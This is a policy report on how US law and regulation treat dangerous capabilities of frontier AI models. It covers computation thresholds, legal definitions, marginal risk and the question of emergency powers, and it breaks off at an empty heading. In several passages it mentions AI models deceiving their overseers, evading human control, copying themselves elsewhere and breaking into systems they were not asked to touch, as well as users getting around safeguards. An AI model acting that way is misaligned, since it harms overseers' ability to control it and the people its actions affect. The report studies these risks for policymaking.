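# Dangerous AI Capabilities, Government Oversight and the Question of Emergency

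## How dangerous capabilities became a reason for government oversight

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Such models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Since 2023 the United States government has treated some of these models' abilities as a national security matter. These abilities, called dangerous capabilities, could cause or substantially assist large-scale harm if someone used them or if the model acted on them. The usual examples are helping untrained people make biological weapons and breaking into computer networks. Officials have cited dangerous capabilities to justify demands for information, testing before release and, in June 2026, a directive after which Anthropic took two models offline. Critics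 answer that a potential capability is not a defined national security crisis, and that Congress wrote some of the powers involved for emergencies.

### Why a model's abilities are partly unknown

Developers train a model by having computers adjust billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Further training then rewards it for completing tasks. Developers choose the data, the size of the model and the amount of computation, but they do not program its abilities individually. Some abilities are by-products of learning others, as when a model that learns to write and repair code also learns much of what an attacker needs to find software flaws. Developers cannot get a full list of a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, so they learn what it can do largely by testing it.

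Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, could detect very complicated software flaws and work out ways to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by early June Anthropic was crediting the model with finding thousands of flaws. Such findings can help a software maker repair a program or a criminal attack it.

When testers act as adversaries to search for dangerous capabilities, the work is called red-teaming. How much they find depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. A success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts.

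Developers also use refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring to prevent misuse of a model's abilities. These safeguards do not remove the abilities, and a thief who copies the weights escapes the access limits and monitoring. A government judging the danger therefore has reason to ask separately about the model's abilities, its safeguards and the security of its weights.

The case for asking about dangerous capabilities before a model is released is mostly about timing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. A company that keeps the weights and sells access can cut users off, but only after they have had some use of the model. Learning early that a model can hack also gives the owners of vulnerable systems a chance to fix them before the model is released. Without a legal duty to report, a government may not even know that a company is training a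 powerful model.

### What the 2023 order required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose a reporting duty, a legal obligation to tell the government about a model, its tests or its incidents (Federal Register, 2023). The duty applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to do so. The order used this term for broadly trained models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or could be easily modified to do so. Biden cited the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industry and national defense, as his authority.

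Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" on any training they were doing or planning and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, what physical and computer security protected them, and the results of red-team tests, along with the steps taken to improve safety. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over any results they had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. As worded, this interim requirement covered only tests that a company had already chosen to run.

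The order also set provisional thresholds, measured in computation, for which models had to be reported. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23, a thousandth as much, if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each cluster. A cluster was covered if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At that speed, 10^26 operations take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs more slowly, but the cluster rule would still have shown officials which sites could train a reportable model within weeks or months.

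In a separate part of section 4.2, Biden directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Unlike the section's other reporting duty, this one rested on a declared national emergency. Biden's letter to Congress, in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), based it on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires a declared emergency with a foreign source. An earlier president had declared that emergency in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

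Biden's account of the order went further than its text. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (Biden administration, 2023), he described the DPA as a law the government uses "in the most urgent of moments", such as war or the pandemic, and promised to make companies prove their most powerful systems safe before use. But Section 4.2 set no safety standard and gave the government no power to stop a release, so a company that reported alarming test results on time would have complied.

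### The Commerce proposal and the revocation

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed a standing rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would notify BIS every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm that every quarter for seven more quarters. BIS kept the 2023 computing-speed threshold for clusters, raised the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines share one data center. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

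The rule would have applied to very few companies. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the yearly burden would be 5,000 hours for all new respondents combined. It also acknowledged that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

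Most of the reasons BIS gave concerned production. Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and security software already used AI, so the government needed to know who was building the strongest models, whether those models worked reliably and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. After these reasons, BIS raised the possibility that foreign adversaries or non-state actors would use the models to develop weapons, and it wanted developers to report "any potentially dangerous capabilities" they had identified. It tied this request to industry too, since the results might show that the defense industrial base needed investment to counter the danger. That emphasis follows from the statute, which concerns the capacity of American industry to support national defense.

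Omaar (2024) objected to the thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The thresholds use computation as a rough proxy for ability. Computation is useful to regulators because a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But it does not directly measure what the model will be able to do, so a rule based on it can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

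BIS had not finished the rule by November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked Order 14110, one of 78 presidential actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A second order that month, number 14179, required officials to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110.

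The revocation removed Biden's instruction but did not change the legal authorities it relied on. Trump told Congress that the 2015 cyber emergency remained in effect. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in its WSGR Data Advisor in 2026 that a president can still use the DPA to demand information from private companies about commercial capabilities that bear on national security.

### The two halves of the dispute

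One half of the dispute is whether the government must show an emergency before it acts. That depends on the statute's trigger, the fact or finding the law requires before the government can use a power. IEEPA grants emergency powers, which the government may use only after someone finds or declares an emergency. Biden claimed no new emergency for the main reporting duty, but his talk of urgent moments and headlines such as Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) made it sound like a crisis measure. Opponents objected that AI presented no national emergency. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) called this argument legally dubious because the DPA's information-gathering section does not require an emergency.

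The other half of the argument is about what the government must show when it needs no emergency to use a power. This depends on the standard of evidence, meaning how strong the proof must be before officials may act. Suppose a test shows that a model correctly explains a difficult step in producing a dangerous pathogen. That result does not establish uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. It also does not establish marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and other models already make possible. Even a flawless explanation adds little for someone who can get the same one elsewhere. The 2023 thresholds required none of this proof. A set amount of computation was enough to trigger the duty to report, but whether it should be enough for anything more intrusive is much harder to settle.

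### Five powers

Government powers over frontier models range roughly from asking questions to switching a model off. The stronger the power, the more serious the consequences of a mistake.

| Power | What the government can do | What a mistaken use costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Demand information about a model, its tests or its incidents | Staff time and some risk that secrets leak |
| Testing | Examine the model, or make the developer submit it to outside examiners | The same, plus exposure of an unreleased product |
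| Delay | Hold a release back for a fixed time or until a review ends | Weeks or months of lost use and sales |
| Blocking or recall | Forbid a release, or force a model already in use off the market | The product itself, and its customers' work |
| Emergency shutdown | Order a running model off at once | Sudden failure of everything that depends on the model |

Executive Order 14110 went no further than reporting requirements. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also covers testing, but only for developers who agree to it. They can give the government access to a model with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing.

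Proposals in Congress go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, which would delay every developer and block those who fail to get it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately under that bill, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals only with shutdown. It would require developers to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce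 Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

A power's legal name does not determine where it falls on the scale. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was legally an export control on access by foreign nationals, but in practice it worked as a recall for everyone.

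### Events since the revocation

- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs Order 14409, which creates the voluntary review.
- **June 12, 2026:** Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce directive, Kahn (2026) reports.
- **June 30, 2026:** Anthropic announces that the government has eased the controls, according to Fortune (2026).
- **July 23, 2026:** Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act.
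- **August 3, 2026:** Companies get a look at a federal plan, the news in SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).
- **September 2026:** Six companies promise audits and internal controls, reports Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
- **December 2026:** The six agree to hire outside auditors by December 31, reports Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

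## What makes a capability dangerous, and how specific the idea is

Each of the five powers, from a request for information to a shutdown order, depends on a claim that a model can do something dangerous, which is a separate question from whether the model or anyone using it will do it.

If a model can find a flaw in the software that runs a hospital's network and write code that exploits it, that is a capability. A tester can demonstrate it on a copy of the software without hurting anyone. If the model also breaks into systems that nobody asked it to touch, it has a harmful tendency, which researchers call a propensity. A criminal who plans to use the model against the hospital has an intention to misuse it, which testers can't discover by testing the model. The harm is what happens to patients when the network fails. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity, as defined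 in Article 3 of the EU AI Act.

A model's capabilities, its tendency to break rules and the risk it poses vary separately. If the hospital repairs the flaw, the risk falls, but the model can do exactly what it could before. A model that often breaks rules may do little damage if it is bad at hacking, and a skilled, obedient model may do a great deal if a criminal uses it.

### The research definitions of 2023

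Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed two sets of tests, one for whether a model is able to cause extreme harm and one for whether it has the propensity to. They listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (such as telling a test from real use) and self-proliferation (escaping its computer and keeping itself running elsewhere).

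"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines extreme harm as, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause such harm, assuming that someone misuses them or that the model uses them harmfully by itself. The rule doesn't consider how likely misuse is. That makes sense for a developer deciding how strong its safeguards need to be, but it means the rule doesn't estimate risk.

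The list also mixes abilities that few businesses want in an assistant, such as building weapons, with ones that many want, such as planning a long project. A law that applied to any model with at least one of the nine abilities would cover a large share of the commercial models of 2026. Shevlane and colleagues expected the worst scenarios to involve several of the abilities together, and they noted that a user can sometimes supply a missing one.

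Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, based a regulatory proposal on the same idea. They defined frontier models as highly capable general models that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they wanted would apply before anyone knew what a model could do. In their view, the models then in use did not appear to have such capabilities. They gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: letting a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, providing unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities, and evading human control through deception.

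Anderljung and colleagues admitted that they did not know where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous", and that their definition was too imprecise for regulatory use. Executive Order 14110 came out less than four months later. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model includes three of their four examples in similar words but leaves out the fourth, disinformation.

### Three meanings of "potentially dangerous"

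Officials and critics both talk about "potential" capabilities, and they can mean three different things by it.

Sometimes the model already has the ability and safeguards block it. For example, it refuses to write an attack plan but writes one when testers switch the safeguards off. Testers then know the ability exists but not whether the safeguards will hold. Anderljung and colleagues noted that users had already found prompts that got around such safeguards.

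In other cases the model lacks the ability but someone could add it cheaply. The usual method is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning a Meta model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Some gains need no training. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that models solve more problems when users tell them to reason step by step or give them a calculator and a search engine. Testers can check whether a modification would add an ability by making it and measuring the result. This possibility matters most for models with published weights, which anyone can modify.

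The third meaning is a forecast that some later model will have the ability. There is no model to test yet, so the evidence consists of trends and results from weaker models. Particular abilities are hard to forecast. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that overall performance had tended to improve smoothly as models grew, but that some specific skills had appeared quite suddenly. They acknowledged that other researchers disputed this.

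Someone who says that a model is "potentially able to help make a weapon" might mean any of the three. The first two are claims about an existing model, and a test could soon prove them wrong. The third is a forecast, which may be reasonable but can't show that a particular model now on sale is dangerous.

### Three legal definitions

The definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register, expressly covers two of these meanings. A model qualified if it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. It still qualified if the developer had added safeguards. Biden gave three examples of these tasks: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically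 finding and exploiting flaws to enable powerful cyber operations, and making it possible to evade human control.

The definition gives no numerical thresholds for "serious", "substantially" or "easily". It does require at least "tens of billions of parameters", so it excluded smaller models regardless of their capabilities. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that AI researchers use the term "foundation model" without a minimum size, and that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities.

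The EU AI Act instead defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative and mentions no dangerous task. Some model will always meet it, even in a year when no model is dangerous. And once newer models overtake a model that can help make a weapon, its capabilities may no longer count as high-impact, even though it can still help make the weapon.

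A second term, "systemic risk", covers the danger. Such a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach alone, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so the term covers much more than national security.

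California's SB 53 is the most exact of the three about harm. As AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
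- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk has to meet both the harm threshold and one item on this list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists all four side by side, which could suggest that any one is enough. It also contrasts the law with New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That test is harder to meet than "foreseeable".

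SB 53 once defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but amendments merged that definition into "catastrophic risk", according to a California Legislature analysis. An ability therefore counts under the California definition only if it creates a foreseeable risk of harm on the stated scale. The scale in the research literature is far larger, with Shevlane and colleagues' examples of extreme harm starting at around 200 times as many deaths and 100 times as much damage.

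The second item, on cyberattacks, does not seem to apply if humans oversee the attack, such as when a gang directs a model step by step while it breaks into a power company. The same model could have met Biden's definition, which covered "enabling" such operations and did not depend on who was in charge.

### Why laws count computation, and where the count goes wrong

Developers cannot use any of these definitions to determine in advance whether their next model will qualify, so lawmakers rely on the amount of computation used in training. In the past, more computation has generally produced better models. When California officials review SB 53's definitions each year, they must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A count of operations meets all three criteria fairly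 well, but a test of dangerous abilities does not meet the first, because developers cannot tell before training whether a model will have those abilities.

For national security, missing a capable model is worse than covering a harmless one, and by the end of 2026 there was good evidence that counting training operations missed some. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

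SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). McCandlish's figures also include that later training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. So most of the 2026 models from Anthropic, a leading AI company, seem to fall outside California's definition, and they would also have fallen outside the main reporting threshold of the 2023 order. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to the post that, because the figures cover only "most" models, Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

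McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would exceed the current threshold of 10^26. An equally capable model would take 10^26 in 2027, which does not exceed the threshold, and 5 × 10^25 in 2028. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, a tenth of the current figure. McCandlish said that this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible. But if the computation needed halved every year, the lower threshold would offset only a little over three years of progress.

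Some developers would rather measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a personal post by Tenobrus, of the evaluation group METR, who was unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computation alone, because much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. If a model picked up most of its hacking skill at that stage, its perplexity score would not show it.

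The EU uses computation only as a first screen. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training computation exceeds a threshold, which the compliance guide *High-impact / systemic risk (AI Regulation)* gives as 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or impact, and it has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This looks like the better design because the threshold gives developers early notice, while officials can still designate a capable model that used little computation. The drawback is that a developer below the threshold can't be sure it is exempt.

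### Is danger a property of the model?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to call a model dangerous. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed a closely related assumption in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. They argue that whether an output does harm depends on who uses it and for what, and the model usually lacks that information. A marketer and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive email and get identical text. A developer cannot make the model safe against fraud without making it useless for marketing, so the main defenses have to be outside the model, such as in email filters.

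Anderljung and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that the harmfulness of a model's action "may depend almost entirely on context" that developers can't see while building the model, and gave a similar example about writing advertising copy. Shevlane and colleagues left out what they called structural risks, which come from the way AI interacts with politics and the economy, because tests of a model reveal little about them.

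The best reply is that a capability claim is narrower than a safety claim. "This model can write a working exploit for this program" is true or false regardless of who the user is, provided the tester states which tools the model had and how many attempts it was given. Such a claim identifies one ingredient of a possible harm. Shevlane and colleagues argued that regulators need to assess both the setting and the model, since a sufficiently capable model could pose risks even in a setting that seems harmless. Developers and governments also have to make some decisions before they know the context. For example, a company about to publish a model's weights knows what the model can do but not who will download it.

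How much context matters also varies with the task. Almost everyone who wants a persuasive email has an innocent reason, but far fewer people have an innocent reason to want full instructions for releasing a pathogen. Requests to find software flaws are harder to judge because defenders need the same output as attackers. Anderljung and colleagues thought this ability could help defense more than offense if defenders find and repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

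Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore a strong argument against taking a model off the market because of an ability alone, since doing so also removes every good use. It gives officials little reason not to ask a developer what its tests found, because they need that information to judge the context.

### Marginal risk

Even in a clearly harmful context, a model's marginal risk may be small. In simplified form, it is the risk with the model minus the risk without it:

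marginal risk = (N₁ × p₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × H₀)

Here N is the number of serious attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm from a success. The subscript 1 stands for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it. If there are ten attempts a year at an attack that would cost $1 billion, each with a 1% chance of success, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If a model raises the chance to 2% and changes nothing else, the expected loss doubles to $200 million, so the marginal risk is $100 million a year.

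Uplift is the part researchers can measure most directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. This estimates the change in p only for the steps the trial includes. Suppose an attack needs two steps and a novice has a 10% chance at each, or 1% overall. A model that raises one of them to 50% raises the total to 5%. If novices can't do the other step at all, even with the model's advice, the total stays at zero. The trial also doesn't measure whether the model would lead more people to try.

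The answer depends heavily on what "without the model" means. SB 53 excludes risk from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot. If developers could cite competitors' models, each could say that its own model added almost nothing, even if the models together made an attack much easier. But removing one model achieves little if an equally capable one is free to download. California's comparison suits a law meant to collect information from many developers. Before a government blocks a single product, it should also consider what users could switch to.

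The exclusion applies only to information. If a model breaks into a network by itself, its developer cannot invoke the exclusion by showing that instructions for the attack were online.

### Six questions for a claim of danger

Critics who call a potential capability too vague to count as a security threat are making several complaints at once, and these apply to some dangers more than others. A claim becomes more specific as it answers six questions: who would cause the harm, by what route, against what, how much harm, how soon, and how much more harm than existing tools allow. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) similarly separates the type of threat from the actor behind it, whether a state or some other group. The table gives the answers available in general terms for the three dangers in the 2023 order.

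| Question | Network intrusion | Help with biological weapons | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Criminals, states, or a model acting alone | Mainly people without expert training | The model itself |
| By what route? | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Advice on design, production or release, followed by work in a laboratory | Deceiving its overseers, or copying itself to other computers |
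| Against what? | Particular programs and networks | People, with no particular target | The developer's controls at first, then unclear |
| How much harm? | From a stolen database to a failed power grid | Possibly mass deaths | No agreed estimate |
| How soon? | Possibly as soon as someone has access | After the laboratory work, if it succeeds | Depends largely on later models |
| How much more than existing tools? | Testers can compare cost and speed with human experts | Trials can compare novices with and without a model | Little to compare it with |

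Network intrusion is the dangerous capability that can be specified most precisely. A tester can name the program and the flaw, show that the exploit works, and compare its cost with what a human specialist would charge. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that models have already found and exploited previously unknown flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The classified threshold in Trump's June 2026 order concerns only cyber capabilities, according to the Federal Register. However, a claim that a model can break into networks indicates little about the severity of harm unless it identifies the target, because an exploit for an obscure program and an exploit for the software behind a power grid are the same kind of capability.

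The possible harm from biological weapons is easier to grasp than how it would come about. The 2023 order specified non-experts, which makes it possible to test the claim that a model helps them make a weapon. But the claim does not specify which steps the model helps with, or whether the same people could have completed them with a search engine. It also leaves out the laboratory work that has to succeed. A well-designed trial can answer some of these questions, which would make the claim nearly as specific as one about hacking, except on timing.

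Loss of control is the least specific of the three, partly because a claim of danger here needs evidence of propensity as well as capability. A model that could deceive its developer but never does so is not out of control. Some of the steps that could lead to loss of control are concrete. Shevlane and colleagues described a model that exploits a flaw in the system around it, earns money online and rents computers to run other AI systems, and testers can try each step separately. What such a model would do next, and to whom, is mostly conjecture. Comparing it with existing tools doesn't help much either, because ordinary software doesn't try to deceive the people running it.

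The legal definitions cover some of the six questions. Biden's specified how each danger could arise but not how much harm it had to cause. California's specifies both and includes a partial comparison with existing sources. The EU's terms list what might be harmed, such as public health and fundamental rights, but not how. None of the three sets a period within which the harm must be likely. "Foreseeable" harm can be years away, so a model can meet the Californian or the European definition when no harm is imminent.

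## What counts as a national emergency, and whether a capability can be one

A legislature can reasonably make companies report a danger that is years away. Emergency powers are harder to defend for such a danger, because they let a president act first and leave Congress to respond. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), declared AI a national emergency, though only the president can do that (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Whether a president could properly declare one because of a model's capabilities depends on what counts as an emergency, and US law leaves much of that open.

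### Which elements are essential

People who call something an emergency usually mean that it threatens to cause grave harm soon, that it arose suddenly, that ordinary measures are too slow to deal with it, and that it is temporary. Some of these criteria matter much more than others.

Grave harm is the easiest criterion to keep in a definition of a national emergency. A burst pipe in a federal office is sudden and urgent, but nobody would give the president special powers to deal with it. The harm need not have started, though. A town can treat an approaching wildfire as an emergency before any house burns.

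In an emergency, the last good chance to prevent the harm has to be near, but the harm itself can be years away. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit the Earth in ten years, and the only mission that could deflect it has to launch within twelve months. The government has to act within the year. This matters for AI because a developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, the last chance to keep the model from them might be the day before publication, even if the laboratory work then took two years.

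An emergency need not be sudden. A dam may crack slowly for thirty years, and the people below still have to leave the day it starts to leak. But if a problem has lasted for decades, people may suspect that the government could have passed a law about it. In 2025, President Trump declared an emergency over trade deficits that his own order called "large and persistent". In *What is an “International Emergency,” and Who Gets to Decide?*, Benn Steil of the Council on Foreign Relations called it specious to treat long-standing deficits as a sudden emergency. AI is a mixed case. Officials have worried publicly about dangerous capabilities since 2023, but a particular capability can appear in a new model with only a few weeks' warning.

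The main justification for emergency powers is that ordinary means are too slow. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a report for Congress, quotes the philosopher John Locke, who thought legislatures too large and slow for some decisions and doubted that laws could provide for every accident. If officials can deal with a danger under ordinary law, they don't need emergency powers, however grave the danger.

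A legislature may also be unwilling to act, rather than slow. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, wrote that when Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to fund a border wall, he became the first president since the 1976 emergencies law to do so expressly to get around Congress in a policy dispute. Congress had already had time to decide. The same objection would apply to a president who used emergency powers to impose an AI bill that Congress had debated and rejected, unless something important had changed since the vote.

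Emergency powers should be temporary because they are justified only while ordinary means are too slow. Once Congress has had time to write a law, the reason for bypassing it is gone, even if the danger remains. Duration is therefore better understood as a limit on the powers than as part of the definition of an emergency. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, President George W. Bush suspended federal wage rules in part of the country on September 8, 2005, and revoked the suspension eight weeks later, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*.

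An emergency, in the sense that justifies special powers, is a grave danger that the government must act on faster than its ordinary procedures allow. A model's capability could create one if officials learned of it shortly before release and had no ordinary power to respond. If Congress gave them a permanent power to test models and delay releases, the same capability might not be an emergency, though the model would be just as dangerous.

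### What three US laws require

American statutes follow this account only in part. Three of them matter most for AI.

| Law | Required finding | Who decides | When it lapses | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | None specified | The president | After a year, unless renewed | Use of emergency powers in other laws |
| IEEPA (1977) | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" with a substantial foreign source | The president | After a year, unless renewed | Control of transactions and property with a foreign interest |
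| Homeland Security Act, 2021 addition | A specific significant cyber incident, past or imminent, that other resources probably can't handle | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After 120 days, unless renewed | Coordination and funding of the response |

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act after its committees discovered that the country had been under a state of emergency for more than 40 years. The Act's main section (U.S. Code, 2009) authorizes the president to declare an emergency but doesn't define one. The president must send the declaration to Congress, publish it, and name the legal provisions officials will rely on before they use them. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* notes that the Act does not explain what powers a declaration gives the president. Those powers are in other statutes, some of which add their own tests. Casey and colleagues counted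 117 such statutes.

Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. After the Supreme Court found this kind of mechanism unconstitutional, Congress switched to a joint resolution. Because the president can veto that, Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency against the president's wishes.

Under IEEPA, the threat must be to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the president must declare an emergency about that particular threat. Section 1701 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* requires a new declaration for any new threat, but it does not require the harm to be imminent. The U.S. Code's *Consultation and reports* also requires the president to tell Congress why he "believes" the circumstances amount to such a threat, without setting a standard of proof.

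For AI, the foreign source is the harder requirement to meet. Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas that can break into a power grid's control systems. If officials fear that foreign hackers will use it, a president can plausibly say that the threat comes from abroad. But if they fear that American criminals will use it, or that it will act by itself, the source is mostly domestic and IEEPA seems not to apply. IEEPA's powers are also limited to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A sale to a customer in another country could easily qualify, but it is much less clear that an American company's tests of its own unreleased model would.

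*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) considers whether a president could use IEEPA to make American developers submit models for government review, but quickly dismisses the idea as a stretched reading of the statute that courts would probably reject.

The 2021 addition to the Homeland Security Act comes closest to the ordinary idea of an emergency. As printed in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, it applies when a specific significant incident has occurred or "is likely to occur imminently". The incident must cause, or be likely to cause, demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health. The addition also requires that other resources fall short, which is a version of the idea that ordinary means won't do.

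Although this test is strict, meeting it gives the government the mildest powers of the three. A declaration lets the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinate the response and draw on a fund for work such as finding and repairing software flaws. According to the U.S. Code's *Sense of Congress*, Congress intended these powers for voluntary assistance. They would not let anyone stop a company from releasing a model.

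Ball and Frazier argue that the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably meet the test. They point to Claude Mythos Preview, which in a British government evaluation could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. They write that widespread economic harm would be likely if even a couple of dozen criminals had a similar model. They leave the judgment to CISA's director, but the statute gives it to the Secretary and forbids delegation.

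Their argument is good on harm and fairly good on timing, because a release has a date. It is weaker on whether the incident is "specific". A prediction that someone will attack something after a release does not obviously describe a specific incident, and the Secretary has to tell Congress which organizations the incident would affect and how. But the definition allows for "a group of related incidents", and the Secretary has to name the attacker only if known. A release that put one identified kind of hospital software at risk would fit the definition much better than a general rise in hacking.

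### Where AI already appears in declared emergencies

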